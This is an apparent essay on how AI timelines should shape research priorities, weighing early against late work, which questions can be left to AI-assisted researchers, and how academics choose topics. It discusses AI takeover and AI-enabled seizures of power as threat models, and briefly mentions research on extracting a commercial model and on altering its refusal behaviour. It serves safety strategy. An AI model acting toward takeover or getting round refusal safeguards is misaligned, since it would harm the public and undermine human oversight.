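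His colleagues' answers varied enormously. Combining the most extreme ones gives results from about 0.1 to about 150 in the first model, so the figure of three is unreliable. On Ord's 2026 dates, AI is more likely to arrive in the next 20 years than in the 50 after that. If the ratio of probabilities is 1 instead of 0.22, and the other answers stay the same, work on "soon" is 15 times as valuable in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second. The other answers would probably have changed by now too, but the growth model no longer clearly favours planning for a late arrival.

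Even so, Ord thinks people who worry about AI give up on slow projects too easily. He used to believe there wasn't time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, publication and the year or more before enough people have read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book's expected value, V × (1 − P(t)), is 0.8V. A book that was more than a quarter better than the alternatives would therefore still be the best choice. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, which means a 10% chance within three years. On his dates, a three-year project would keep 90% of its value and a twelve-year project about half.

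Someone who expects advanced AI sooner would discount the book more heavily. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, with a 37% chance that such AI would arrive after January 2033, when the next US presidential term ends. On that forecast, a book begun in March 2026 would keep between 37% and 50% of its value. It could still be the best choice if it were several times as good as anything quicker, and Ord told Wiblin that some slow projects have ten or a hundred times the impact.

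Forecasts can also change substantially in less time than it takes to write a book. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could replace a leading AI company's software engineers moved in three months from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Ord's calculation leaves out how many other people will be working on the problem, a factor he discusses separately. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work has extra value now. He says that in some cases this matters more than the chance of being late.

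In Cotton-Barratt's first model, each result makes more difference if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. Suppose a result is worth ten times as much if AI arrives early, as his colleagues' median answer implies, and the chance of that is one in five. Research that is useful immediately is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 units. Equally good research that takes five years is worth only 0.8, because it misses the early arrival. That is 29% of the value, rather than the 80% that the probabilities alone would suggest, so the slower research would have to be three and a half times as good to be worth as much.

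This applies better to a technical project than to Ord's book. If the book's main effect is to bring people into a growing field, the second model is more accurate. A given percentage increase in the field is then worth about the same whenever AI arrives, so 80% is a reasonable estimate.

### Should people prepare for 2027, 2035 or 2045?

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They ask which scenario gives people the best chance to do good.

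In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably develops the AI, progress is then very fast, and governments have had little time to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, AI has spread through the economy and people have had longer to get used to it, but China has a substantial chance of being in the lead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. People concerned about safety have had almost two decades longer to learn and gather resources than in the 2027 scenario, though they may have less influence over whoever is building the AI.

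MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI takes over. The other is to make the future better if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. They value these as follows:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in risk × value of the future without a takeover

value of improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding a takeover

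People who want to prevent a takeover often look only at how much they could reduce the risk. But survival is worth more in some scenarios than in others. To estimate how much more, each author guessed the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to enough people with good values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. Multiplying the four gives a rough value for the future without a takeover:

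| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's guesses for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order of the years. Both authors rate 2035 highest. They think 2027 carries a greater risk that very few people end up with all the power, and 2045 carries a greater risk that authoritarian governments control much of the future.

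On these figures, survival is worth about 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prepare for 2027 instead only if they could lower the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, they would need to lower it by about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

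Whether someone meets this condition depends on what they have to offer. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet it, because skilled people will be scarce if AI comes early. Funders probably don't, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, which would make it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Funders should therefore focus on dates closer to 2035, when they may also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

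For people trying to improve the future if there is no takeover, the authors tentatively suggest later dates, such as 2045. They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late, which makes other improvements more likely to matter. They don't know whether those improvements would be larger or smaller, so this is their least certain recommendation.

The authors call some of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have rated 2027 highest. The comparison gives better reasons for including the value of survival than for choosing any particular year.

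There is still a good case for concentrating on an early arrival of AI. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney points out that people can predict the next few years better, that fewer others will have time to help if AI comes early, and that switching from an early date to a later one is easier than the reverse. People who prepare for 2028 can make new plans if AI hasn't arrived by 2030, but people who prepare for 2040 can't recover the time if it arrives in 2028. Much of the early work also stays useful because, as MacAskill and Taylor note, it builds a research community that can move on to other problems. When AGI was likely to come early in Cook and Corlouer's model, saving money for a late arrival was only occasionally the best strategy.

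Which arrival date to plan for also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Delaney observes that if the overall risk is low, most of it may come from AI arriving unusually early, so people should prepare for that. If the risk is very high, the situation may be hopeless if AI arrives early, and extra work may do more good in scenarios where humanity has longer to prepare. Delaney thinks the reasons for preparing early are somewhat stronger and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. That is between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's dates and about 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast.

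Switching later is least useful for work with many steps that must be done in sequence, because someone who decides in 2035 that a research field should have been started in 2026 can't recover the lost years. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He thinks governments do far too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may be relying too heavily on an early arrival.

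In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares the choice to planning for a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. He says the town below needs an evacuation plan at once, but should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later. Different people can do the two jobs. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives very soon, and high-school students on the possibility that it arrives later, even if they all agree about when it is likely to come.

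## Which questions can be left to later researchers with better tools?

A deferrable question, which some writers call "puntable", is one that people can leave to later, better-equipped researchers without much loss. Ord's idea of nearsightedness implies that researchers who work closer in time to a problem will see it more clearly. Also, if AI systems come to do most of the research, a question that would take a person two years today might take an afternoon in 2032.

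### The case for postponing

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob address this question in *Which questions can't we punt?*, which Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted in February 2026. They note that there are more open questions about AI strategy than people have time to answer. At some point AI systems will do much of this research, and more people will probably take it up too. A month of work from 2026 will then be a very small part of the total, and could turn out to be worth a hundredth or less of what it seems worth today.

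The work keeps its value if it helps someone before the extra capacity arrives, or if it makes that capacity arrive sooner or work better. The three therefore conclude that strategy researchers should mostly study decisions people must make before then, even if some later questions matter more.

The memo describes an early period that ends a month or two after capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times its present level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce results. The memo's "eyeballed guess" is that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from the memo's date, that means early 2031, with a range from summer 2027 to early 2041.

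For any particular question, though, the dates matter less than the order in which things happen. Someone will need the answer at one uncertain date, and ample help will arrive at another. Working on the question now is useful mainly if the need comes first:

value of working now ≈ value if no help comes × chance that people need the answer before help arrives

If AI improves faster than expected, governments will probably have to cope with it sooner but also get good advice from it sooner. People with very different AI timelines may therefore agree about which questions to defer.

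People could still disagree about the order in which AI will gain abilities. If it gets good at strategic research later than at other things, a great deal will happen before then, and people will have to deal with it mostly by themselves. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob admit that nobody knows which abilities will come first. They also assume that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations come before big ones. If AI went from its present level to superintelligence in a few weeks, people might never have both good AI advice and the time to use it.

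The three don't want every researcher to follow this plan, and think there is also a place for people who follow their curiosity. But they would like more of the field to ask what human minds need to understand over the next few years, and to ruthlessly leave out the rest.

### What to study now in law and AI welfare

The plan sorts individual questions rather than whole fields. Some fields mostly concern the later period, such as space governance and the alignment of superintelligent AI, which means making sure that it has the goals its makers intend. In these fields, the three would assume that a question can wait unless somebody has a particular reason to study it now. They divide up law and AI welfare roughly as follows:

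| | Worth studying now | Better left until later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | How could the law manage weaker AI systems? What do legal systems do for society today, and could other institutions do it? | What legal system would let people live alongside superintelligent AI agents? |
| AI welfare | Which AI systems would deserve moral consideration, and when might they exist? What will the public come to believe about them? | Which ways of deploying an AI system improve its welfare? How exactly should companies respond to what AI systems report about themselves? |

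Nobody knows whether a world with superintelligent agents will have anything like present legal systems. Later researchers will have a better idea, and AI will be able to help them design laws for that world. Laws for weaker AI systems are more urgent because legislators will need them first. These laws may also be a stepping stone to whatever legal system comes next.

AI welfare concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if they do. Detailed questions about treatment can wait only if large numbers of such systems are not about to appear. The three assume this, but in case they are wrong, they would continue some research on provisional measures and on what to do if people had to make an irreversible choice early and with poor information.

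One reader agreed that the postponed welfare questions could wait but saw a stronger case for doing other welfare research now, because bad norms might become permanent before anyone has good answers. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since the three also want to know which early decisions about AI welfare will be hard to undo.

Some exceptions apply in every field. It is usually worth asking when a problem will arise, since the whole plan depends on that. It is also worth getting a quick, rough answer to a question that seems deferrable, in case it can't wait. More surprisingly, the three give high priority to basic concepts, such as what sort of thing an AI system is. They think AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones, so a good new concept could stay useful for longer than most work. The same reader was sceptical, because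 this work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

People also need some picture of the later period to know what to aim for, but the three suggest studying only what might happen until the world economy has grown about a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can start from a later point, reason backwards through several unfamiliar eras, and reach a reliable conclusion.

### What if the help never comes?

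In a comment on the memo, Ord wrote that the argument works if people know for certain which topics will receive over a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the results. He thinks they usually don't, and that the uncertainty makes a large difference.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that later researchers will do more than a hundred times as much work on some topic, and a 50% chance that they will add almost nothing. If they add nothing, today's work has its full value. If they do a hundred times as much, it has about a hundredth of that value. On average it is worth:

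0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

The prospect of help therefore only halves the value of working on the topic now. With a 90% chance of help, the value falls to about a tenth:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

Ord points out that the good a particular person can do differs enormously between topics. Someone's best late topic may well be more than twice as valuable as their best early one, in which case they should stay with it even after halving its value. He therefore treats the chance of later help as one factor, which counts for more as the chance rises but doesn't rule out late topics altogether.

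We can estimate the value of extra work today by calculating its value for each amount of work later researchers might do, then averaging the results. Suppose they are equally likely to do nothing, as much as people have done already, or a hundred times as much. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total, today's extra work is worth 1, 1/2 and 1/101 of its full value in the three cases, or about 50% on average. Nearly all of that comes from the first two cases, in which little help arrives. Using only the average amount of later work, about 34 times what people have done already, would give a misleading estimate of 3%.

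Ord also considered how a whole community should divide its time between topics. He assumed logarithmic returns, as 80,000 Hours does, so that if people have already done W units of work on a topic, one more unit adds k/W, where k depends on the topic's importance. Take two equally important topics, one early and one late, and let q be the chance that later help makes today's work on the late topic redundant. One more unit of work is then worth:

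on the early topic: k ÷ W(early)

on the late topic: (1 − q) × k ÷ W(late)

If one of these is larger, the community would do better to move some work to that topic. As people move, the total there rises and the value of the next unit falls. They should stop when the two values are equal, which happens when:

W(late) = (1 − q) × W(early)

So if 100 people work on the early topic and there is a 50% chance that later help will make work on the late topic redundant, 50 people should work on the late topic. If the chance is 90%, 10 people should. If the late topic is five times as important, these numbers rise to 250 and 50. The share never falls to zero while there is any chance that help won't come, because on this assumption the first work on an untouched topic is extremely valuable.

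This is more than the low-effort first-pass answers the memo recommends. But the rule applies to the total amount of work, so new researchers don't each have to divide their week in these proportions. If 40 people already work on a late topic that should have 10, the next person should work on something else.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's mathematics but had two doubts about how to use it. First, he thought researchers should look specifically at the situations in which help doesn't come, because their work may do more or less good there than usual. Suppose there is a 90% chance of help. If so few people work on the problem in the remaining cases that each result does three times as much good, today's work is worth 30% of its ordinary value (0.1 × 3) rather than 10%. If those cases are so bad that each result does only a third as much good, today's work is worth about 3%.

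Cotton-Barratt thinks situations without timely help look significantly worse, but he doesn't know whether people have more influence over them. He adds that researchers may be able to make timely help more likely, which could be among the most useful things they do.

Cotton-Barratt's second doubt was about Ord's remark that it would be hard to be over 90% sure of later help. After a technological singularity, a period of extremely rapid progress, some tasks will have become very easy. People may not do a task as soon as it is possible, but Cotton-Barratt thinks it can be more than 90% likely that they will have done it once it is very easy. He compares this to predicting, before the industrial revolution, that people would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

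Ord replied that it is technically correct to focus on cases where good AI advice doesn't arrive in time, but that he can't tell whether doing so changes the answer. Within a project it is fairly easy, since a researcher can imagine that situation and write for it, but it is harder when choosing between projects. He still thinks people can be more than 90% sure of AI help on only a few topics. Researchers outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. People might need the analysis early so that others have time to get used to its ideas. And AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

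The disagreement about 90% matters because today's work is worth about 11% of its full value if the chance of help is 90%, but only about 2% if the chance is 99%. The higher figure is a much stronger reason to leave a topic for later.

Cotton-Barratt's prediction about the moon would have come true, because countries agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the first landing. But getting better at thinking in general doesn't guarantee good thinking on every topic in time, especially if AI's abilities develop as unevenly as Ord expects. A chance above 90% seems reasonable for questions that need only more analysis, and that nobody will have to act on until long after AI is good at such analysis. How to divide up distant galaxies is probably one such question. A chance that high seems too optimistic for questions where people have to be persuaded, or where the leading AI companies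 would have to choose to do the work.

### Work that can't wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) considers a more extreme version of the argument for postponing. On this view, people need to solve only alignment, because if they fail, AI takes over and nothing else matters, and if they succeed, superintelligent AI solves everything else.

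MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon be much faster at discovering drugs, searching for them by hand today makes a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, though they would like at least a few people to become experts in it.

But some problems will arise before the AI that could solve them exists. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. By the time superintelligent AI existed, the group would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI acting alone, because AI systems could seize power more easily with help from people who already had some.

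Other problems arrive late but take a long time to prepare for. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and AI may not speed this up much. Politicians and company heads usually hold their positions for years, so voters or shareholders who want more responsible people in charge when superintelligent AI arrives may have to act well beforehand. The new leaders will also need time to learn about AI, because humans won't learn much faster during an intelligence explosion.

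One reader of the memo suggested that the case for postponing is weakest for work such as defences against engineered diseases. Strategic research is almost entirely thinking, so AI can speed up nearly all of it. Defences also need equipment and organisation, and if people put off that work, the next stage may move too fast for them to catch up. Strategy researchers can still help early by working out which preparations have long lead times.

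Researchers may also have to work on a question early because a choice made now will influence later ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had survived almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. A rule about mining asteroids could become the model for claims on everything beyond the Solar System.

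This seems to conflict with the memo, which treats space governance as a field to postpone. Most of the conflict disappears when the field is divided into smaller questions. How to share out galaxies can wait, but if diplomats are about to write a new treaty, it is urgent to work out whether it should require broad international consent before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System. Such a rule would also postpone the harder question until people have better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some restrictions could be temporary or begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's.

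Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to share power and resources if they develop superintelligent AI first. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the average is the same and the risk is much lower. Once a country has won, it has little reason to make the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same is true within a country, where almost everyone might now support limits on the power of any small group. Research on how to make such promises binding therefore needs to be done early, even though the promises are about a much later time.

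People can also improve the help they will get from AI systems by collecting data the systems will need or writing down clear questions for them. A government whose purchasing rules prevent it from buying advanced AI could change those rules now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting useful AI even a few months earlier could be very valuable during a period of rapid change, since it might then arrive before the problem does.

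Finally, somebody has to judge the answers. One reader of the memo compared handing research to AI with hiring an employee, which is easier if you know how to do the job. On this view, people should do some work even on deferrable questions, so that they can recognise a good answer and explain what they want. The reader also wondered whether strategy researchers should do any strategy for its own sake, or only try to make the handover go well. In practice these may be nearly the same, since producing good strategic research is one way to show an AI system what it looks like.

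Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or changes. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, perhaps because they were better at spotting problems in such cases or because the answers were worse. Either way, someone without the expertise would have found it harder to know what to ask for next.

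### Think now, build later

Two posts from 2025 apply these ideas to research on AI safety. In the first, a researcher looked back at five papers from 2024 and asked whether each would have been better done later. The researcher's rule for 2025 was to begin a large project only with a clear reason to do it that year, because AI was quickly making research code easier to write.

Three of the five papers seemed well timed. The first showed how to extract part of a commercial language model. Better AI might soon have cut the researcher's share of the mathematics to a few days, but the work was urgent because people should normally report a security flaw before someone exploits it. The second surveyed problems in AI safety. The third described a simple way to change whether a model refuses harmful requests, and other researchers soon built on it.

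The other two took a lot of engineering to produce results that people couldn't yet fully use. For one, the team built a platform for a contest between attackers and defenders of language models. The models were soon out of date, and the researcher thought the same contest would be cheaper and more informative in 2026. The other, a 56-page paper on testing AI forecasters, was written before there were good ones to test. A quick 15-page version might have been enough.

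The researcher suggests assuming, as a rule of thumb, that coding time halves each year. Suppose a project needs eight months of coding and two months of thinking. If it starts today, it will finish in ten months. If it starts in two years, the coding will take only two months and the thinking will still take two, so it will finish 28 months from now. Waiting saves six months of work but delays the answer by 18 months.

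Waiting is worthwhile if the answer isn't urgent and there is something equally useful to do in the meantime. Since the later project takes four months instead of ten, it does more good per month of work as long as the answer keeps more than 40% of its value despite the delay. The contest would probably have met this condition, but an answer about a security flaw probably wouldn't.

The post compares waiting for better tools to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 with better engines might reach a distant star before one launched in 2025. The comparison makes waiting look slightly better than it is, because programmers can often change tools halfway through a project, while a probe can't change engines on the way. If better tools halved three years of coding, a team that waited a year for them could finish six months before a team that started at once, but only if the second team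 never switched to the better tools.

One reader pointed out that if nearly everything is better done later, the only work left to do now is building more capable AI, just as the only work to do before launching a probe is building better engines. Another liked the idea of saving effort for a final sprint on safety, but worried that people would misjudge the timing and start too late.

The second post seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that people should continue some research they have no hope of finishing before powerful AI arrives. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that have goals and make decisions. Humans could take decades to turn this theory into practical methods, but even a half-finished theory would let them tell future AI systems what to research and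 why. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement.

Nesov's argument holds even if AI is certain to arrive soon. On this view, unfinished research has an early deadline, the date when people start handing research over to AI. By then, the theory needs to be clear enough for someone else to continue, even if it is far from complete.

Several readers accepted this in principle but thought Nesov had overrated such work. One guessed that short timelines still cut its usefulness by a factor of ten. Distant theory takes time away from work on the safety of present systems, and if the theory is mistaken, it could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. The same reader suspected that theorists might like the argument because it lets them carry on as before. The reader was right to compare this research with other work, which Nesov's short post doesn't do.

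Readers also disagreed about whether any AI system would take up the research. One thought AI company leaders would decide, so theorists should first persuade them the research is worthwhile. Another replied that several companies sell access to nearly their best models, so outside researchers could direct the work themselves. A third answered that once AI can speed up AI research, the companies will keep most of their computing power for their own projects. If so, an unfinished theory needs a supporter inside a company as well as a clear statement of its open problems.

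A more basic objection was that people may not be able to trust the AI systems that take over the research. Someone who can't tell whether a proof or a safety method is sound gains little from having an AI system finish it. One reader concluded that the most useful things to prepare are ways to check an approach and evidence about whether it could work at all.

The two posts are fairly compatible. The first researcher advises people to leave building until it takes little effort, and Nesov asks them to work out what is worth building. One of Nesov's readers drew the same conclusion and listed the delay of engineering-heavy projects among the consequences of planning to hand research over. The posts differ most on long theoretical projects with no early use. Under the first researcher's rule, people would need a reason to do such a project this year. Nesov gives one, but only for the parts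 that would change what people ask AI to do.

### More ideas than anyone can test

AI will speed up some stages of research more than others, though much of this section has treated research capacity as a single quantity that might rise a hundredfold. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and surveyed over 600 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research.

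In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists also reported a substantial need to check AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages hold up the work.

The survey records what scientists believe about their own work. A growing backlog also isn't necessarily bad, because a scientist with fifty untested ideas may choose a better one than a scientist with five. But other accounts describe the same difficulty. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) reports that AI is helping less in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate the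 coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight spent on reading, analysis and writing and two on an experiment. If AI makes everything except the experiment a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over two months, so it is less than five times as fast overall. Codreanu makes a similar point in the interview with Gamble, saying that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

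A question that needs only thought may be safe to leave until a hundred times as much thinking is available. If it also needs a slow experiment, later researchers will be less well equipped to answer it than they seem, unless someone starts the experiment now. One of Nesov's readers gave the example of ageing research, much of which follows slow changes in the body over many years. AI may be far better than people at interpreting the records, but it will have more to interpret if people have already spent decades collecting them.

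## Why do academics choose the questions they do?

Taking deadlines seriously would sometimes mean giving up or postponing a fascinating question, and few academics seem to choose their topics this way. In *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Amanda Askell says academics tend to choose whatever is interesting as a puzzle, and are pleased if it also seems important. She would like them to care less about interest and more about a mixture of importance and urgency. She has also warned about "intelligence traps" and "glorified crossword puzzles", problems that are interesting to solve but unimportant by any test.

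Askell had just finished a doctorate on infinite ethics. She thought the subject was more than an intellectual puzzle, because it shows that several very plausible moral principles can't all be true, and giving one up could change the right answer in ordinary cases too. But she agreed that it probably wasn't urgent, and she wasn't sure she would choose the same topics again. She was moving into the ethics and policy of AI, which she considered both important and urgent.

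### The attraction of a problem with a solution

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of why scientists like puzzles. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he describes how an established field works within a paradigm, a set of past achievements that its members learn from and agree on. The encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm supplies both the puzzles and the tools for solving them.

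For Kuhn, a puzzle must have an assured solution and rules for what counts as solving it, but the answer doesn't have to matter. A jigsaw made of pieces picked at random from two boxes might have no solution, so failing to complete it wouldn't show a lack of skill. Kuhn thought that finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace might also have no solution. A paradigm can cut a field off from pressing social problems because researchers can't state them in terms they know how to work with.

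Part of his evidence is that scientists regularly refuse work that repeats what others have done, such as taking more measurements with an existing instrument or calculating tables of where the planets will be. That work could often give them equally useful information, yet they will spend years building a better instrument, even when they can roughly predict what it will show. The challenge of finding a new way to get information can explain this preference, but the value of the information can't.

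Kuhn doesn't fault scientists for sticking to problems they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough. He thinks this is partly why fields advance quickly, and people enter science for many reasons, including a wish to be useful. His examples come from the history of physics and chemistry, so they don't show how common the practice is across universities today.

In a 1986 talk, "You and Your Research", the mathematician Richard Hamming recalled asking chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but he and his colleagues at Bell Labs didn't work on them because nobody knew how to begin.

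Hamming's test therefore combines importance with tractability. Keeping them separate is clearer, because a problem's tractability can change suddenly without its importance changing. Hamming knew this, and said that great scientists keep ten or twenty big problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to make progress on one.

That is good advice for questions that can wait. If a question has a deadline, someone may have to work on it before there is a good approach, because finding one takes time.

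Anders Sandberg, who was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, is also wary of the biggest problems. In 80,000 Hours' *How to choose a research topic*, he says that a problem that remains unsolved after a lot of effort might need a new approach, but is more likely to be very hard or badly posed. His example is President Nixon's "war on cancer". Researchers realised that cancer was many problems, with no single cure.

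This suggests that Kuhn was only partly right about cancer. Curing all of it may not be a puzzle, but working out how one protein helps one kind of tumour to grow certainly is, and cancer now receives a larger share of medical research than its share of the world's ill health. Researchers can often turn a pressing problem into puzzles, but they then risk choosing among the puzzles by how satisfying each would be to solve.

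Preferring solvable problems is partly good judgement. It would be harder to defend choosing a problem mainly because it is famously difficult, as Bostrom suspected some Fields medallists had done.

### Topics that came with the job

Many researchers don't really choose their topics, so curiosity explains less than it seems to. Sandberg spent several years studying memory because of a deal between his professor and an institute. He thinks this is a big problem in neuroscience, where a professor will probably steer a new student into a very narrow subfield. The student can write excellent papers there, but probably won't solve any important problem.

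Leah Pierson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, makes a similar observation in *Picking Research Projects That Matter* (2022). She says that many of her fellow students began their doctorates unsure what to study and ended up deciding between several projects. Most had worked in only a few areas, so advice to follow their passion often didn't help. Such students could choose a more important or more urgent topic without giving up anything they loved.

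The need to publish also limits which questions academics choose. Askell points out that an academic job in the United States gives less freedom than people imagine, because for five to seven years before tenure a philosopher has to publish in top journals, which may accept only a fairly narrow set of topics. Her example is a practical paper on how to assess the information a project would provide, which its author may have to set aside if they know that no journal in the field will take it. A think tank whose staff share the author's aims might allow more freedom, even though its researchers can't work on whatever they like.

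These delays are long compared with some of the deadlines. Askell spent two years on a master's degree and six and a half on a doctorate. Someone who started in 2026, took the same time, and then needed five years to get tenure would be free to choose their topics in about 2040. That is two years after Ord's median date for transformative AI, without counting the postdoctoral job that usually follows a doctorate.

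Credit for being first can also draw people to the wrong questions. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, even if a rival was a week behind. The mathematician in the earlier example would do about three times as much good by working on a neglected problem as by joining the race to solve a popular one, although solving the neglected problem would bring only a tenth of the yearly benefit. If colleagues give credit in proportion to the yearly benefit, the popular result earns 100 units of credit and the neglected one earns 10. Even with only a one-in-five chance of winning the race, the mathematician can expect 20 units from entering it, twice as much as from the neglected problem.

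Credit limits crowding somewhat. If twenty equally strong groups were racing, each could expect only 5 units of credit, and some would do better to leave. But on these figures, groups have a reason to keep joining until there are ten, long after an extra one has stopped making much difference to when the result arrives. A race also makes everyone hurry, which can look like urgency, but the rivals set the deadline, and it may have nothing to do with when anyone needs the result.

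Some work earns little credit because researchers in the field have forgotten it. At a computational neuroscience conference, Sandberg saw a poster on the same topic as his own last poster. The graduate student who made it had reached the same conclusion without hearing of the research Sandberg had published six years earlier.

Sandberg adds that the least-studied subjects often don't exist as fields yet, so they have no obvious source of money. He suggests looking for neglected questions by drawing up a grid of the subjects you know and checking for combinations that nobody is working on. Getting a grant for one, he says, takes "a really good salesman".

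### Cautious science and unfamiliar risks

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher of science Adrian Currie argues that these pressures together create a particular weakness. He distinguishes cold searches, in which people methodically try the solutions closest to what they already believe, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He takes the idea from research on child development, in which adults usually solve problems more efficiently but young children do better when the answer follows an unusual pattern.

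What matters is how widely the whole community searches. Cautious scientists can still cover a lot of ground if they start from very different places. Currie thinks modern science makes this unlikely, for several connected reasons:

- Scientists depend on their peers for jobs, grants and publication, so they do well by working on what their peers already find interesting.
- Funders often ask for explicit goals in advance, which makes exploratory work hard to propose.
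- The head of a large laboratory who takes a gamble also risks the careers of the junior scientists who work there.
- Research that crosses disciplines tends to appear in less prestigious journals, because the leading ones publish the core business of their own field.
- Even an open-minded look at a disreputable idea can damage a scientist's good name.

Competition for jobs makes this worse. Currie cites a survey of more than 5,000 early-career scientists, three quarters of whom intended to pursue careers in science. But in Britain only three or four in a hundred doctoral students will get a permanent university post. With those odds, few people will add to the risk by choosing a strange topic.

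Currie accepts that cold searching may well be the best approach for most of science, but thinks it suits existential risk badly. The risks from new technology have no precedents to learn from, and nobody has a complete list of them. Existential risks also involve many systems that affect one another. An extreme solar flare, for instance, could destroy every satellite. To know how bad that would be, someone would have to work out how failures in trade, transport, health care and communications would make each other worse, and no single discipline covers all of those.

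A scientist who warns that a new technology is dangerous may drive money and colleagues away from their own field, so the people best placed to notice a risk early have a reason to keep quiet.

Currie calls a scientific community well adapted when its incentives help it achieve the results people want, given how hard those results are to get. He concludes that science is badly adapted to existential risk by this standard. He compares the subject to conservation biology, where researchers often have to make recommendations before they are comfortable with the evidence, and to palaeontology, where researchers make progress from scraps of evidence by combining many methods and speculating freely.

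The argument is informal, and Currie calls the list of causes speculative and incomplete. He also warns against assuming that more competition always makes science more cautious, because some formal models of how laboratories succeed and spread don't clearly support that.

Creativity is also different from urgency. A wide search may take decades. If a decision is due next year, the most useful study may be a dull one that applies a reliable method to the right question. Currie's argument works best for risks that nobody has identified yet, since a cautious community could miss them altogether and never learn that there was a deadline.

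### What scientists will pay for freedom

If researchers disliked these constraints and valued the freedom to follow their own interests, we would expect them to give something up for it. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Some employers let their scientists pursue and publish their own projects. Stern compared different job offers to the same biologists, rather than average salaries, because the most able people may get both more money and more freedom. He found that the offers with more scientific freedom paid less.

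Suppose a biologist turns down a job paying $100,000 a year for one that pays $90,000 and lets her publish. The second job must then offer something worth at least $10,000 a year to her. Part of that may be the pleasure of following her own ideas, but part may be an investment, since publications would help her get a better job later.

Stern's comparison also can't show what researchers do with their freedom. A biologist might accept lower pay to study a neglected tropical disease or to study an elegant but useless enzyme, so a taste for science doesn't imply a preference for unimportant questions.

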